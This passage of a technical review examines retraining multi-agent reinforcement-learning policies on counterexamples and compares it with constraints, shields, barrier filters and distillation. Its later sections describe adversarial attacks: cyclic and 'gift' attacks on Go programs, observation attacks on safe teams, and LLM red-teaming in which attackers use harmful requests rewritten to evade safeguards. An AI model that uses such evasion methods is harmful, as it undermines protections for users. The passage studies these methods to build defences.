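| Adversarial | Violated a rule, all scenarios | 42.4% | 13.2–13.3% |

Training on counterexamples roughly halved the chance of breaking a rule in an ordinary encounter, from 21.7 per cent to between 10.0 and 10.8 per cent. But ships trained this way also had more encounters, so their violation rate across all ordinary scenarios fell by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds of about one point. The share of voyages that reached the goal also fell by about 30 points, which outweighs the small reduction in violations for ordinary traffic.

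The benefit was much larger in adversarial scenarios, where violations fell by more than two thirds, although all four versions reached the goal in only 26.3 to 30.6 per cent of these scenarios. The test is somewhat biased towards the new method, because Müller and colleagues drew the scenarios from the pools used to train the ships that learned from counterexamples, and the control had never trained on that kind of traffic.

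Müller and colleagues see a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal, and their sample voyages show the retrained ships making wider turns. The training data may have worsened the performance loss, because every scenario came from the search for violations, whereas *VESPA* kept half of its episodes ordinary. The ship experiment did not test mixed training data, so it cannot show how much of the performance loss was avoidable.

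### Repairs that cause new failures

A retrained policy can pass when the search that found its counterexamples is repeated, yet perform worse in other situations. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using a two-legged robot that has to cross rough ground for 300 steps without falling. They ran random testing and five fuzzers for 12 hours each. To exclude impossible starts, they counted a crash only if a second, more reliable policy could avoid it.

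They then retrained the robot separately on the crashes each tool had found. Every training set contained 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from the robot's ordinary training data. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be selected as an ordinary step, so crash steps made up about 53 per cent of the training samples. Finally, they ran every tool on each retrained robot for another 12 hours to search for crashes.

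The table shows the change in the number of crashes found by three of the tools. The last column gives the number of failures among 1,000 random starts that the original robot had handled safely.

| Crashes used for retraining | Random testing | MDPFuzz | QDFuzz | New failures in 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −25% | −51% | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −11% | −20% | −59% | 9 |
| CureFuzz | +48% | +26% | −58% | 13 |
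| Generative model | +28% | +15% | +3% | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −18% | −7% | −80% | 14 |
| QDFuzz | +15% | +31% | −42% | 15 |

QDFuzz, which looks for failures with varied behaviour, had the best result when each tool checked its own repair. The number of crashes it found fell from 2,418 to 1,414. But MDPFuzz found 11,702 crashes in the same retrained robot, up from 8,952 in the original. Checking the repair with QDFuzz alone would have suggested that the robot was safer. The same caution applies to the aircraft networks that Pang and colleagues retrained, since they tested the repair with the tool that had found the crashes.

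Retraining on the crashes that SeqDivFuzz found was the only repair that reduced the crash count for all six tools. This fuzzer stops runs that resemble earlier ones, and it had found 85 crashes in the original robot, compared with MDPFuzz's 8,952. Kang and colleagues think its more varied crashes gave training signals that transferred better. Their text reports improvements of 17.5 to 79.5 per cent, but the lowest figure in their table is 2.0 per cent.

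This explanation is uncertain because almost any further training might disrupt the particular failures that QDFuzz finds. Retraining reduced QDFuzz's count by 42 to 80 per cent for five of the six crash sources. One of those five was CureFuzz, a fuzzer that seeks out unfamiliar states, even though retraining on its crashes made the robot considerably worse under random testing. The comparison does not include a robot retrained on ordinary data alone, which would have tested this possibility. The retraining tables also do not report the spread across repeated runs.

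On random starts, new failures offset most or all of the repairs. The original robot failed from 16 of the 1,000 starts. Retraining on MDPFuzz's crashes fixed 12 of these failures but introduced 9 new ones, leaving 13. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes also fixed 12 but introduced 15, leaving 19. Retraining on the crashes from random testing fixed 10 and introduced 20, leaving 26.

Retraining Wei and colleagues' driving network produced a better balance between repairs and new failures. The original network completed 68.4 per cent of 8,000 test drives. The table shows the percentage of drives in each group that the retrained networks completed safely.

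| Outcome with the original network | Share of drives | Ordinary training continued | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 68.4% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Timed out | 23.1% | 4.9% | 45.9% |
| Collision, at fault | 3.8% | 30.0% | 38.9% |
| Collision, not at fault | 4.5% | 9.3% | 38.0% |
| Left the road | 0.2% | 33.3% | 40.7% |

These shares imply that the full method repaired about 1,110 drives and made about 270 previously successful drives fail. Continued training repaired about 220 and made about 200 fail. Wei and colleagues continued ordinary training throughout the repair, which may have limited the number of new failures. Three quarters of the repaired drives had originally timed out, so the method mainly improved task completion. The two methods were closer on at-fault collisions, and the results varied considerably between seeds.

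### From single agents to teams

The single-agent experiments can show whether counterexamples add anything to further training, because the environment responds to actions the same way before and after the repair. In a team, retraining also changes the other agents. If a platoon stops colliding after refinement, the rear car may have learned to brake earlier, or the lead car may have stopped braking so hard. In the second case, the rear car would still crash behind an unfamiliar leader. Comparing retraining with and without counterexample starts, as *VESPA* does, would measure the total effect on a team but would not distinguish between these explanations.

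Wei and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a team because many cars share the network during training. In the tests, however, the retrained network controls one car, and fixed policies control the rest. The results therefore show how one retrained car behaves among unchanged cars, whereas refining a whole platoon changes every car at once. Wei and colleagues reject corrections that harm other vehicles, but they leave measuring whether those vehicles are safer around the retrained car to future work. The cars also have separate goals, so the experiment does not test a joint task such as carrying a package.

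Specifications can also conflict in ways that an experiment with one learning agent avoids. Müller and colleagues limited their study to two vessels because a third could create situations with no lawful action. A ship might have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and, at the same time, turn away from another crossing ahead. In a team, a search could return many such counterexamples, and retraining on them would reduce reward without making compliance possible.

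Researchers could separate some of these effects by mixing old and new policies in the same team, which Gangopadhyay and colleagues did not do. A platoon of three cars has eight combinations, since each car can run either the original or the refined network, even if all the cars shared one network during training. If replacing only the rear car's policy prevents a collision, the repair does not depend on changes in the other cars. If the collision disappears only when all three cars use the new policy, the repair depends on coordination and could fail when the platoon meets a car without the same training. Running all eight combinations from the same starts, and recording both violations and return, would also show which agent's change reduces the team's return.

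## The cost in task reward, compared with constraints and shields

A repaired team can lose reward by taking a detour, by stopping short of its goal, or by performing worse from starting states that were never dangerous. A detour often loses little reward. In the small grid, agent A2's safe route earns as much as its route through the fire. A team that stops short loses all the reward it would have earned for reaching the goal, and agent A1 loses 16 by waiting below the fire instead of going on.

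No safe route leads from A1's start to the goal, so the team has to give up the goal's reward. The team may also give up the reward in cases where a safe route exists but the first stage missed it.

Changes to the shared weights can reduce the average return more than detours or stops on the repaired trajectories, because they affect every start. Suppose a team earns 100 per episode and breaks its specification from 2 per cent of starts. If every repaired trajectory loses 5 to a detour, the average return falls by 0.1. If the team instead stops and earns nothing from those starts, the average falls by 2. A weight change that lowers the return by only 3 from each of the other starts reduces the average by 2.94. Counting corrected counterexamples would not reveal this loss.

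### The variation distance

The evidence that Gangopadhyay and colleagues give for a small change is the variation distance, a measure from the 2021 single-agent study. They sample 1,000 random trajectories from the original policy, pair each with the corresponding trajectory of the refined policy, and add the failure trajectories and their corrected versions. The distance is

D = (1/n) · Σᵢ √( Σₜ |sᵢₜ − s′ᵢₜ|² ),

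where n is the number of pairs, sᵢₜ is the state at step t of trajectory i under the original policy, and s′ᵢₜ is the state at the same step under the refined one. The averages were 2.97 for the walking robots, 7.09 for the platoon and 5.09 for the ant, with standard deviations of 1.33, 0.18 and 1.57.

The formula does not include reward, so a small distance does not imply a small loss of reward. Suppose a car drives 10 metres in ten steps and earns a reward of 10 if it reaches the finishing line.

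| Refined trajectory | Variation distance | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 0 | 10 |
| Identical until the last step, then stops 0.1 m short | 0.1 | 0 |
| Runs 3 m to one side throughout, then crosses the line | 9.5 | 10 |

The distance between a car's new trajectory and the original does not determine how much reward the car loses. The car that stops short has barely moved from the original trajectory but has lost its whole reward, while the car in the other lane is far from the original and has lost none.

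The three published values are also hard to interpret individually because they depend on the units of the state and the length of the run. For example, a constant difference of 0.1 gives a distance of 1 after 100 steps and 2 after 400. The platoon's 7.09 is therefore not evidence that refinement changed the platoon more than it changed the walking robots.

If the platoon's small standard deviation describes the spread across trajectories, almost every trajectory moved by about 7, including those that were already safe. That would be surprising for a targeted repair. Chance could explain part of it, because these policies sample their actions and two runs of the same policy can differ. Gangopadhyay and colleagues don't report the distance between repeated runs of the original policy, which would show how much of the change was due to chance.

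### Limits on average cost

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also explain why they used neither constrained training nor shields, the two established ways of making a team safe. They write that constrained training often earns poor rewards and is prone to design errors. They say shields need engineering expertise and continuous monitoring, and cause delays when they take over from the policy.

Constrained training keeps safety separate from reward by giving each violation a cost. It looks for the policy that maximises

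E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost and d is a limit chosen by the engineer. Gu, Kuba and colleagues brought this approach to teams in 2021 with Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation, or MACPO. At each update, it searches among policies close to the current one for the highest predicted reward within the cost limit. A related method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. In refinement, the engineer has to choose the corresponding penalty weight, β.

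*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with ordinary MAPPO. The agents had to cover a set of landmarks without getting too close to one another or leaving the area.

| Method | Return | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | −900 | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | −960 | 8.4% | 80.9% |
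| MACPO | −1,019 | 2.3% | 72.7% |

In this task, the objection about poor reward holds for MACPO, which removed most violations but covered 12 percentage points fewer landmarks. MAPPO-Lagrangian lost only 4 points but left more than a quarter of the violations. Deng and colleagues define the violation rate as 1 minus the share of landmarks covered, but that would give 15.2 per cent for MAPPO instead of the reported 31.2, so the figures probably count breaches of the two safety rules.

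A limit on average cost also permits serious failures if they are rare. If each crash adds a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.02 per episode, a team may crash in one episode out of 50. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for imposing constraints at every moment instead in *HMARL-CBF*. A limit of zero would exclude crashes in principle, and Adalat and colleagues set that limit for the constrained methods in their experiments. But training only estimates the cost from sampled runs, so a policy can appear to meet the limit and still crash occasionally.

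### Shields built from contracts

A shield does not change the policy's weights, so it cannot cause the side effects that retraining a shared network can. If the policy already chose only permitted actions from a given starting state, its behaviour from that state stays the same.

Shields reduce task reward when they block actions that would have been safe. A central shield that controls the whole team can block just the unsafe combinations of actions. Separate shields need no central controller, but they also block some safe combinations. At the junction, separate shields let each car go only if that was safe whatever the other car did, so both waited.

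Adalat and colleagues recover the lost combination with a contract, which is a set of promises with one for each agent. If one car promises always to wait, the other is free to go. Their algorithm builds the shields in four steps:

1. It combines statements supplied by the engineer, such as "the gap ahead of this car is safe", into candidate contracts. It keeps those whose promises together imply the team's specification.
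2. It turns each promise into an automaton that tracks whether the agent has broken it, and joins these automata to a finite model of the environment.
3. In each state, it looks for a set of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination leads to another acceptable state. It deletes states where no such sets exist and repeats the check until nothing more needs deleting. If the starting state remains, the contract is certified.
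4. During training, it tries the certified contracts in turn and favours those with a high recent team return.

A team using a certified contract provably never breaks its specification, provided the finite model is exact. The shields also provably need not reduce reward beyond what safety requires, as long as some certified contract permits the best safe policy. Neither result guarantees that training will find that contract or policy.

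In one of their six tasks, ordinary shields keep the team safe but prevent it from finishing. Two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to the goal. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. Separate shields have to allow for a holder stepping off its plate, so they never let the runner enter a doorway. If a contract requires the holders to stay on their plates, the runner can cross.

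In three of the six tasks, including this one, no set of separate shields could enforce the chosen specification. Where such shields were possible, Adalat and colleagues report that agents using contracts earned more reward and approached the results of a shielded central policy. They show the rewards only as curves from three training runs, so the size of the gain is unclear.

The objection about engineering expertise still applies. For a platoon with one uncontrolled lead car and two followers, the algorithm examined 12,001 candidate contracts and certified 22, so it automated most of the search. But the engineer had to supply the finite model and the statements from which the algorithm builds promises. In the pressure plate task, the algorithm considered only two candidates, and the supplied statements already included the useful idea that a holder should not abandon its plate. Refinement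 also needs design work on the safety margins, the ranges of starting conditions and the penalty weight, and mistakes in the margins can misdirect its search.

Contracts and ordinary shields did not slow training much. One training run for the platoon took 0.73 hours with contracts, 0.77 with ordinary shields and 0.72 with neither, not counting the time to build the contracts. Adalat and colleagues do not report how long the shields take to select permitted actions during operation.

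### Control barrier functions

Shields of this kind need a finite model. A control barrier function does a similar job for continuous positions and speeds by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. In its simplest form, the condition is

dφ/dt ≥ −α · φ,

where φ is the margin and α is a positive constant. Suppose two cars must stay 5 metres apart and α is 0.5 per second. At a gap of 9 metres the margin is 4, so the gap may close at up to 2 metres per second. At 7 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second. The permitted speed falls to zero along with the margin, so cars that start safe and always meet the condition remain safe.

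A safety filter applies this rule to a trained policy. At each step, it changes the policy's action only as much as needed to meet the condition for every pair of agents and every obstacle. It does this by solving a quadratic program, which minimises the squared distance from the policy's action subject to linear constraints. Vehicles with momentum need a stricter condition that allows for braking.

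Deng and colleagues train a network to imitate such a filter, which avoids solving the optimisation problem during operation. They first train a team with MAPPO and freeze its policy. A second network then adds a correction to each action, which should be close to zero when the agents are far from danger. Like refinement, this method starts from an existing policy, but it leaves the original weights unchanged.

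In the landmark task, the corrected team had a violation rate of 3.3 per cent, a return of −938 and 82.9 per cent of landmarks covered. Compared with MAPPO alone, it had about 90 per cent fewer violations, and its coverage was 2 percentage points lower. Its violation rate was close to MACPO's 2.3 per cent, given standard deviations of about 2 points for both, but its coverage was 10 points higher. This is evidence that a team can become much safer without losing as much coverage as MACPO did.

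Two of the paper's claims are too strong. Deng and colleagues report zero violations, but their own figure shows some. The barrier condition guarantees safety only if it always holds, and a network trained to reduce the average error may break it in some states. They also say the method loses less than 5 per cent of task efficiency. The return did fall by 4.2 per cent, but that percentage depends on where the return's zero point is set. Adding 1,100 to every return would leave the task unchanged but make the same difference a fall of 19 per cent.

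#### Safe agents that get stuck

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents with a safety layer fail to reach their goals. The layer replaces the quadratic program with a direct formula that removes the unsafe part of each proposed action. It requires more distance when agents approach quickly, adding v² / (2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the braking capacity. An agent that approaches an obstacle at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 extra metres. It therefore starts braking well before the last safe state, which the second stage of refinement may fail to do.

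The experiment compared a simple controller that heads straight for the goal, the same controller with the safety layer, and the safety layer with a learned planner that sets intermediate targets. The table shows four of the six tasks. An agent counts as successful only if it stays safe and reaches its goal.

| Task | Controller only: safe / successful | With safety layer | With layer and learned planner |
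|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all the goals | 32.2% / 32.2% | 97.6% / 49.2% | 99.8% / 87.3% |
| One goal each | 62.4% / 59.9% | 98.8% / 71.0% | 99.7% / 71.9% |
| One goal each, steering like a bicycle | 61.0% / 59.2% | 97.2% / 54.7% | 98.6% / 64.7% |
| Drones in three dimensions | 74.4% / 40.0% | 99.6% / 42.9% | 99.8% / 93.7% |

In the first task, almost every agent that avoided a collision under the simple controller also reached its goal. With the safety layer, nearly all the agents were safe, but only half of the safe ones reached their goals. In the bicycle task, adding the layer even lowered the success rate. A planner trained with the layer recovered much of the loss in the first and last tasks, but hardly helped when each agent had its own goal. Comparing refinement with a filter added to a policy trained without it would therefore overstate how much filters must reduce task performance.

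Guo and colleagues prove that their layer keeps the team safe in continuous time, but up to 2 per cent of agents still broke a safety rule. They attribute this to the simulator's discrete steps, errors in estimating neighbours' states, and the fact that each agent considers only its nearest neighbours. The layer can also fail when an agent faces more constraints at once than it has directions of control. They also say the method is poorly suited to transporting objects and other tasks with complex physical contact, which would rule out the two robots carrying a package.

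Ahmad and colleagues instead use a high-level policy to choose a skill for each vehicle, and a quadratic program with barrier functions and learned settings to carry out the skill safely. In simulated traffic, they report success and safety rates of at least 95 per cent. Their safety theorem holds only if the program can find an action that meets every barrier condition at each step, and such an action may not exist in a crowded junction.

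Solving a quadratic program at every step also slows training. Guo and colleagues estimate that a full training run on the same hardware takes 9.4 hours with their formula and 136.8 hours with a quadratic program.

### Distilling a safety filter into the policy

If a policy could learn to act as its filter would, the filter could be switched off after training, but removing it without further measures is dangerous. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used soft actor-critic, a standard learning method, to train a team of three agents behind a filter. Without the filter, the team collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes. During training, the filter had corrected every unsafe action before it could do harm, so the critic never learned that those actions were dangerous.

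In their solution, the policy learns from the actions that the filter allowed instead of from its own proposals. It also trains on artificial states in which agents are close to a collision and moving towards it. The filter calculates a safe action for each of these states, and the policy learns to imitate that action. No agent has to execute a dangerous action, and no collisions were recorded in the training runs.

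This resembles the first stage of refinement, which also trains a network on safe actions for dangerous situations. In refinement, a sub-policy has to find those actions by trial and error. The filter can calculate them immediately, but only because it has equations for the agents' motion and for each constraint. Gadipudi and colleagues train their policies from scratch, so they do not test whether a filter could supply corrections for an existing team's counterexamples.

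The policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter. A third of these episodes involved a single agent, leaving 1,200 with a team of three. The hardest setting had three agents with momentum and four obstacles:

| Training method | Episodes with a collision | Agents reaching their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic behind a filter | 98.3% | 100% |
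| Learning only from permitted actions | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| Permitted actions and distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% |
| CBF-RL, an earlier method with safety rewards | 44.0% | 11.4% |

Distillation removed the remaining collisions, but about 6 per cent fewer agents reached their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that agents wait at narrow gaps. They also suggest that the scenes themselves limit success, since the filter's own success rate was only 95 per cent. But in their other results, with less weight on imitating the filter, 97.9 per cent of agents reached their goals, still without a collision.

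The lower weight had a drawback in larger teams. The next table shows the results when the same policies, trained with three agents, controlled 16 agents among two obstacles.

| Weight on imitating the filter | Goals reached, 3 agents | Collisions, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.9% | 0% | 36.0% |
| 25 | 94.7% | 0% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 93.4% | 0% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0% | 1.3% |

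The lowest weight would look best in tests of only the original team, but it is by far the most dangerous in a larger team. A refined policy could have the same weakness if engineers choose its penalty weight by testing it only under familiar conditions.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how much imitation error is tolerable for agents that control their velocity directly. If the policy misses the barrier condition by at most ν at every step, the margin never falls below −ν/α, so errors do not accumulate over time. Their filter keeps agents an extra 0.075 metres from obstacles and uses α = 3 per second, so agents cannot hit an obstacle if their policy always misses the condition by less than 0.225 metres per second. For agents with momentum, the corresponding bound can use up most of the extra distance, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests instead. In 18 flights with three or five small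 drones, they recorded one collision, which they traced to the policy and not to errors in following its commands.

Their timings suggest that the objection about delay applies mainly to larger groups of agents. The joint filter took 0.3 milliseconds for three agents and 16.9 for twenty, compared with 0.6 milliseconds per agent for the distilled policy. The control period was 50 milliseconds, so filtering would hardly delay a platoon of three cars, although a central filter also has to gather every agent's state first. For twenty agents, filtering would use about a third of the control period. Refinement avoids this delay because it needs no filter in operation, but distillation has the same advantage.

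### What a fair comparison would hold equal

These results do not show whether refinement loses more or less reward than the other methods. MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and Deng and colleagues' correction were tested on the same task, so their figures are comparable. That experiment did not include refinement, and the remaining methods were tested in different environments.

These studies also measure safety differently. Gangopadhyay and colleagues count how many known counterexamples remain. Guo and colleagues count agents that stay safe for a whole run, while Gadipudi and colleagues count episodes with any collision. If 99 per cent of agents stay safe in teams of three, the share of episodes with a violation could be from 1 to 3 per cent, depending on how often agents fail in the same episode.

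A fair experiment would give every method the same trained team, specifications, simulator and number of training steps, including steps spent searching for counterexamples. It would report separately the time spent building contracts or solving filters. Methods that use equations of motion have an advantage over those that only run simulations, so the comparison should either give the equations to all methods or state which methods had them. A control group should continue ordinary training for the same number of steps.

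The tests should use new starting states, some ordinary and some chosen by a search that none of the methods used for training. Experimenters should record violations and task return for each start, and repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds. Averaging the results separately for starts that were safe before refinement and starts that were unsafe would distinguish the return lost by correcting unsafe behavior from the damage that changes to the shared weights do elsewhere.

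Each method also has a setting that trades reward for safety: the penalty weight in refinement, the cost limit in constrained training, α in a barrier function and the imitation weight in distillation. A comparison at one setting per method may reflect only how cautiously the engineer chose those settings. Running each method at several settings would show how much return each one retains at the same violation rate.

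Finally, the experiment needs an estimate of the best return that any safe team could earn. In small tasks, a central policy with a central shield can provide one, as in Adalat and colleagues' experiments. If that policy also stops short of the goal from a given start, the lost reward is probably due to the specification. If it reaches the goal safely, the method under test has lost reward that a safe team could have earned.

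## Whether retrained policies survive a new search for failures

A retrained policy may pass on its old counterexamples because it now acts more safely in general, or only because it has learned the right response to those particular situations. The 200 further search runs on the refined walking robots cannot fully distinguish these explanations, since the same kind of search produced the original counterexamples. A harder test is to train a new opponent that earns reward when the corrected policy fails. The opponent can then adapt to whatever weaknesses the retraining left. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that MADRID searches for bad settings without training an opponent.

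Gangopadhyay and colleagues did not train opponents against their refined teams. The most detailed test of this kind was on a single program that plays the board game Go.

### A Go program retrained on its losses

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than humans. It learned by playing against itself and picks moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the "cyclic attack", in which an opponent gets KataGo to form a closed ring of stones and then captures the ring. The opponent loses to amateurs but beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games.

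In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Two of them retrained the program on its losses:

- **Hand-built positions.** KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions based on the attack.
- **Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence nine times. The program played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. The opponent then trained against the new program.

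The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design had caused the weakness.

All three held up well against the old attack. The program trained on hand-built positions never lost to the original opponent, and the transformer lost only 2.5 per cent of games to it. In the repeated rounds, after training against an opponent, each program beat it in more than 95 per cent of games. New opponents did much better. In the table, "visits" measures how much the program searches before each move, and the last column compares the computation used to train the opponent with that used for the program.

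| Defence | New opponent | Visits | Opponent's wins | Opponent's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round opponent | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
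| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Most of the new opponents still used rings, with differences in the ring's size or in the stones inside it that a human player would hardly notice. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general. The gift attack instead induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this attack and from a newer cyclic attack to the training data, and Tseng and colleagues then trained the opponent in the third row.

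Retraining made the program harder to beat. The separately trained opponent won 81 per cent of games against the program after nine rounds of retraining when the program used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. The original opponent still won 72 per cent of games against the undefended program at ten million visits.

This protection somewhat reduced ordinary playing strength. With equal search, the undefended program beat the nine-round program in 66 per cent of games. Go should be a favourable case because losing a game is both the failure and a loss of reward, so safety and performance need not conflict.

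Later results follow the same pattern. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2024 program by Wu and colleagues, combining convolutional and transformer layers, that was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar test on a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. After retraining, successful attacks on the network's main weak point fell from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new attacker found another weak point, and most of its successful attacks used that one. Accuracy on ordinary data also fell, from about 96 to 94.5 per cent.

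### Attacks on teams trained to be safe

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked cooperative teams. The teams had learned through MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and two other methods that limit safety cost, not through counterexamples. In one task, six agents control two robotic hands that turn objects around each other. A violation occurs whenever a certain finger moves beyond its permitted range.

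The attacker slightly alters the observations of some agents while the team is operating. It has full access to the policies and critics, and it accounts for the other agents' attempts to compensate. The table shows results for attacks on three of the six agents and for random noise of the same maximum size.

| Training method | Cost, no attack | Cost, random noise | Cost, attack | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack |
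|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 | 526.3 | 537.6 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 542.7 | 552.4 |

The attack raised the safety cost for every team without lowering the average reward, so an engineer who monitored only task performance would miss it. The MAPPO-Lagrangian team is the clearest example of a hidden safety failure, because it had no violations under normal conditions or random noise, yet its safety cost still rose under attack.

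Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the increase in cost from a single attacked step. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the alteration and to the square of the number of attacked agents. Growth in practice can be slower. MACPO's cost rose by 40, 60 and 64 above its normal level with one, two and three agents attacked, whereas growth with the square would have made the second and third increases 160 and 360.

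Zhu and colleagues did not retrain the teams, so their study gives no evidence on whether retraining helps. They suggest comparing predicted with observed safety costs during operation. They also suggest training teams on altered observations, a method that has made single agents more robust.

### Fixed and moving counterexamples

Retraining on a fixed set C of counterexamples looks for the policy π with the highest average score on that set:

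max over π of average over c in C of J(π, c),

where J is the score for safety and task performance. A policy can do well by handling each member of C separately, as the Go programs seem to have done with their rings. If an attacker keeps learning, the aim becomes

max over π of min over a of J(π, a),

where a is the attacker's strategy. Whenever the policy improves against one attack, the attacker has a reason to look for another.

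Refinement with repeated searches lies between the two, because the set changes only after each round of retraining. Neither approach is certain to finish. The proofs that a repair loop ends cover only simple models, and training against a learning attacker can cycle if the policy forgets earlier attacks. Tseng and colleagues kept games from all previous rounds in the program's training data, and they think this is why it could still beat the early opponents.

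An attacker that learns must also produce varied attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that training attacker and defender together tended to make the attacks more alike, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the same problem when it trained one attacker against one defender. Using many defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied.

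### Training a team of language models against attackers

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to teams of three language-model agents that solve problems together. The attackers first learn from about 4,000 harmful requests rewritten to get past safeguards. Attackers and defenders then train against each other. The defenders earn reward for safe responses and correct answers, with safety counting twice as much as correctness in the first half of training and half as much in the second.

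Each agent has its own network, whereas the agents in Gangopadhyay and colleagues' teams share one. An agent's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for its side. Suppose that early in training all three defenders answer correctly but one responds unsafely. Apart from a small reward for formatting, they earn 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The average is 0.83, so the unsafe agent has an advantage of −1.33 and the others 0.67. By this formula, however, if all three make the same mistake, each has an advantage of 0 and learns nothing from it.

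The next table covers the larger of two model sizes, in teams where every agent can message every other. An attack succeeds if the team's final output is harmful. The contagion rate is the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point.

| What the attack alters | Success, before | Success, after | Contagion, before | Contagion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's profile | 33.7% | 0.0% | 43.1% | 2.6% |
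| Messages, in maths tasks | 33.3% | 3.3% | 67.8% | 45.2% |
| User's instructions, in maths tasks | 28.3% | 6.7% | 48.8% | 36.1% |
| User's instructions, in coding tasks | 34.9% | 14.9% | 60.9% | 40.5% |

Harmful final outputs became much rarer, but in three of the four tests more than a third of the agents still behaved unsafely at some point. Pan and colleagues say this contagion stayed below 35 per cent, but their results for the smaller model reach 50.4 per cent. Adding a guard agent to an untrained team also prevented most harmful outputs in these tests, where attacks succeeded between 3.0 and 17.9 per cent of the time.

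Task accuracy fell by at most 3 per cent for the smaller model and rose on all three benchmarks for the larger one. Pan and colleagues also trained defenders against a fixed pool of attacks. Training against attackers that learned instead reduced the success of attacks on an agent's profile by a further 12 per cent, but made little difference to the other two kinds of attack. All these tests used existing attack methods, and none trained a new attacker against the finished team, which is the test that the Go programs failed.

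### Self-play between attacker and defender

Jaques (2025) argued in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* that repairing a model with a fixed collection of attacks is the wrong approach, because attackers trained against an unchanging model keep finding the same few exploits. She presented a method in which one language model acts as both attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe it in full in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The model rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers it as the defender. A second model judges the answer, and the defender loses points for giving harmful help or refusing a harmless request.

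The word "provably" refers to a theorem about the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. A refusal scores 0, and the defender can always refuse, so its average score v at equilibrium is at least 0. If any request gave the defender less than v, the attacker would switch to it. No request can therefore bring the score below 0, so the judge rates every response as safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach an exact equilibrium, so the theorem does not guarantee that the models they trained are safe.

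Jaques reported up to 95 per cent fewer harmful outputs and 5 per cent more refusals. The 95 per cent is a best case that matches one model's result on plainly worded harmful requests, where harmful answers fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. Averaged across nine measures of safety, the improvement ranged from 33 to 45 per cent among the four models that already had safety training.

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training on fixed attacks. The results below are for a 14-billion-parameter model. "Ordinary examples" are the original model's answers, added to keep the model useful. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's.

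| Training | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary examples | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play and ordinary examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play produced safer models than training on fixed attacks, but they refused slightly more harmless requests. Adding ordinary examples to the training restored the quality of the answers but lost some of the safety gain. Even with these examples, another model's preference rate fell from 24.7 to 21.4 per cent.

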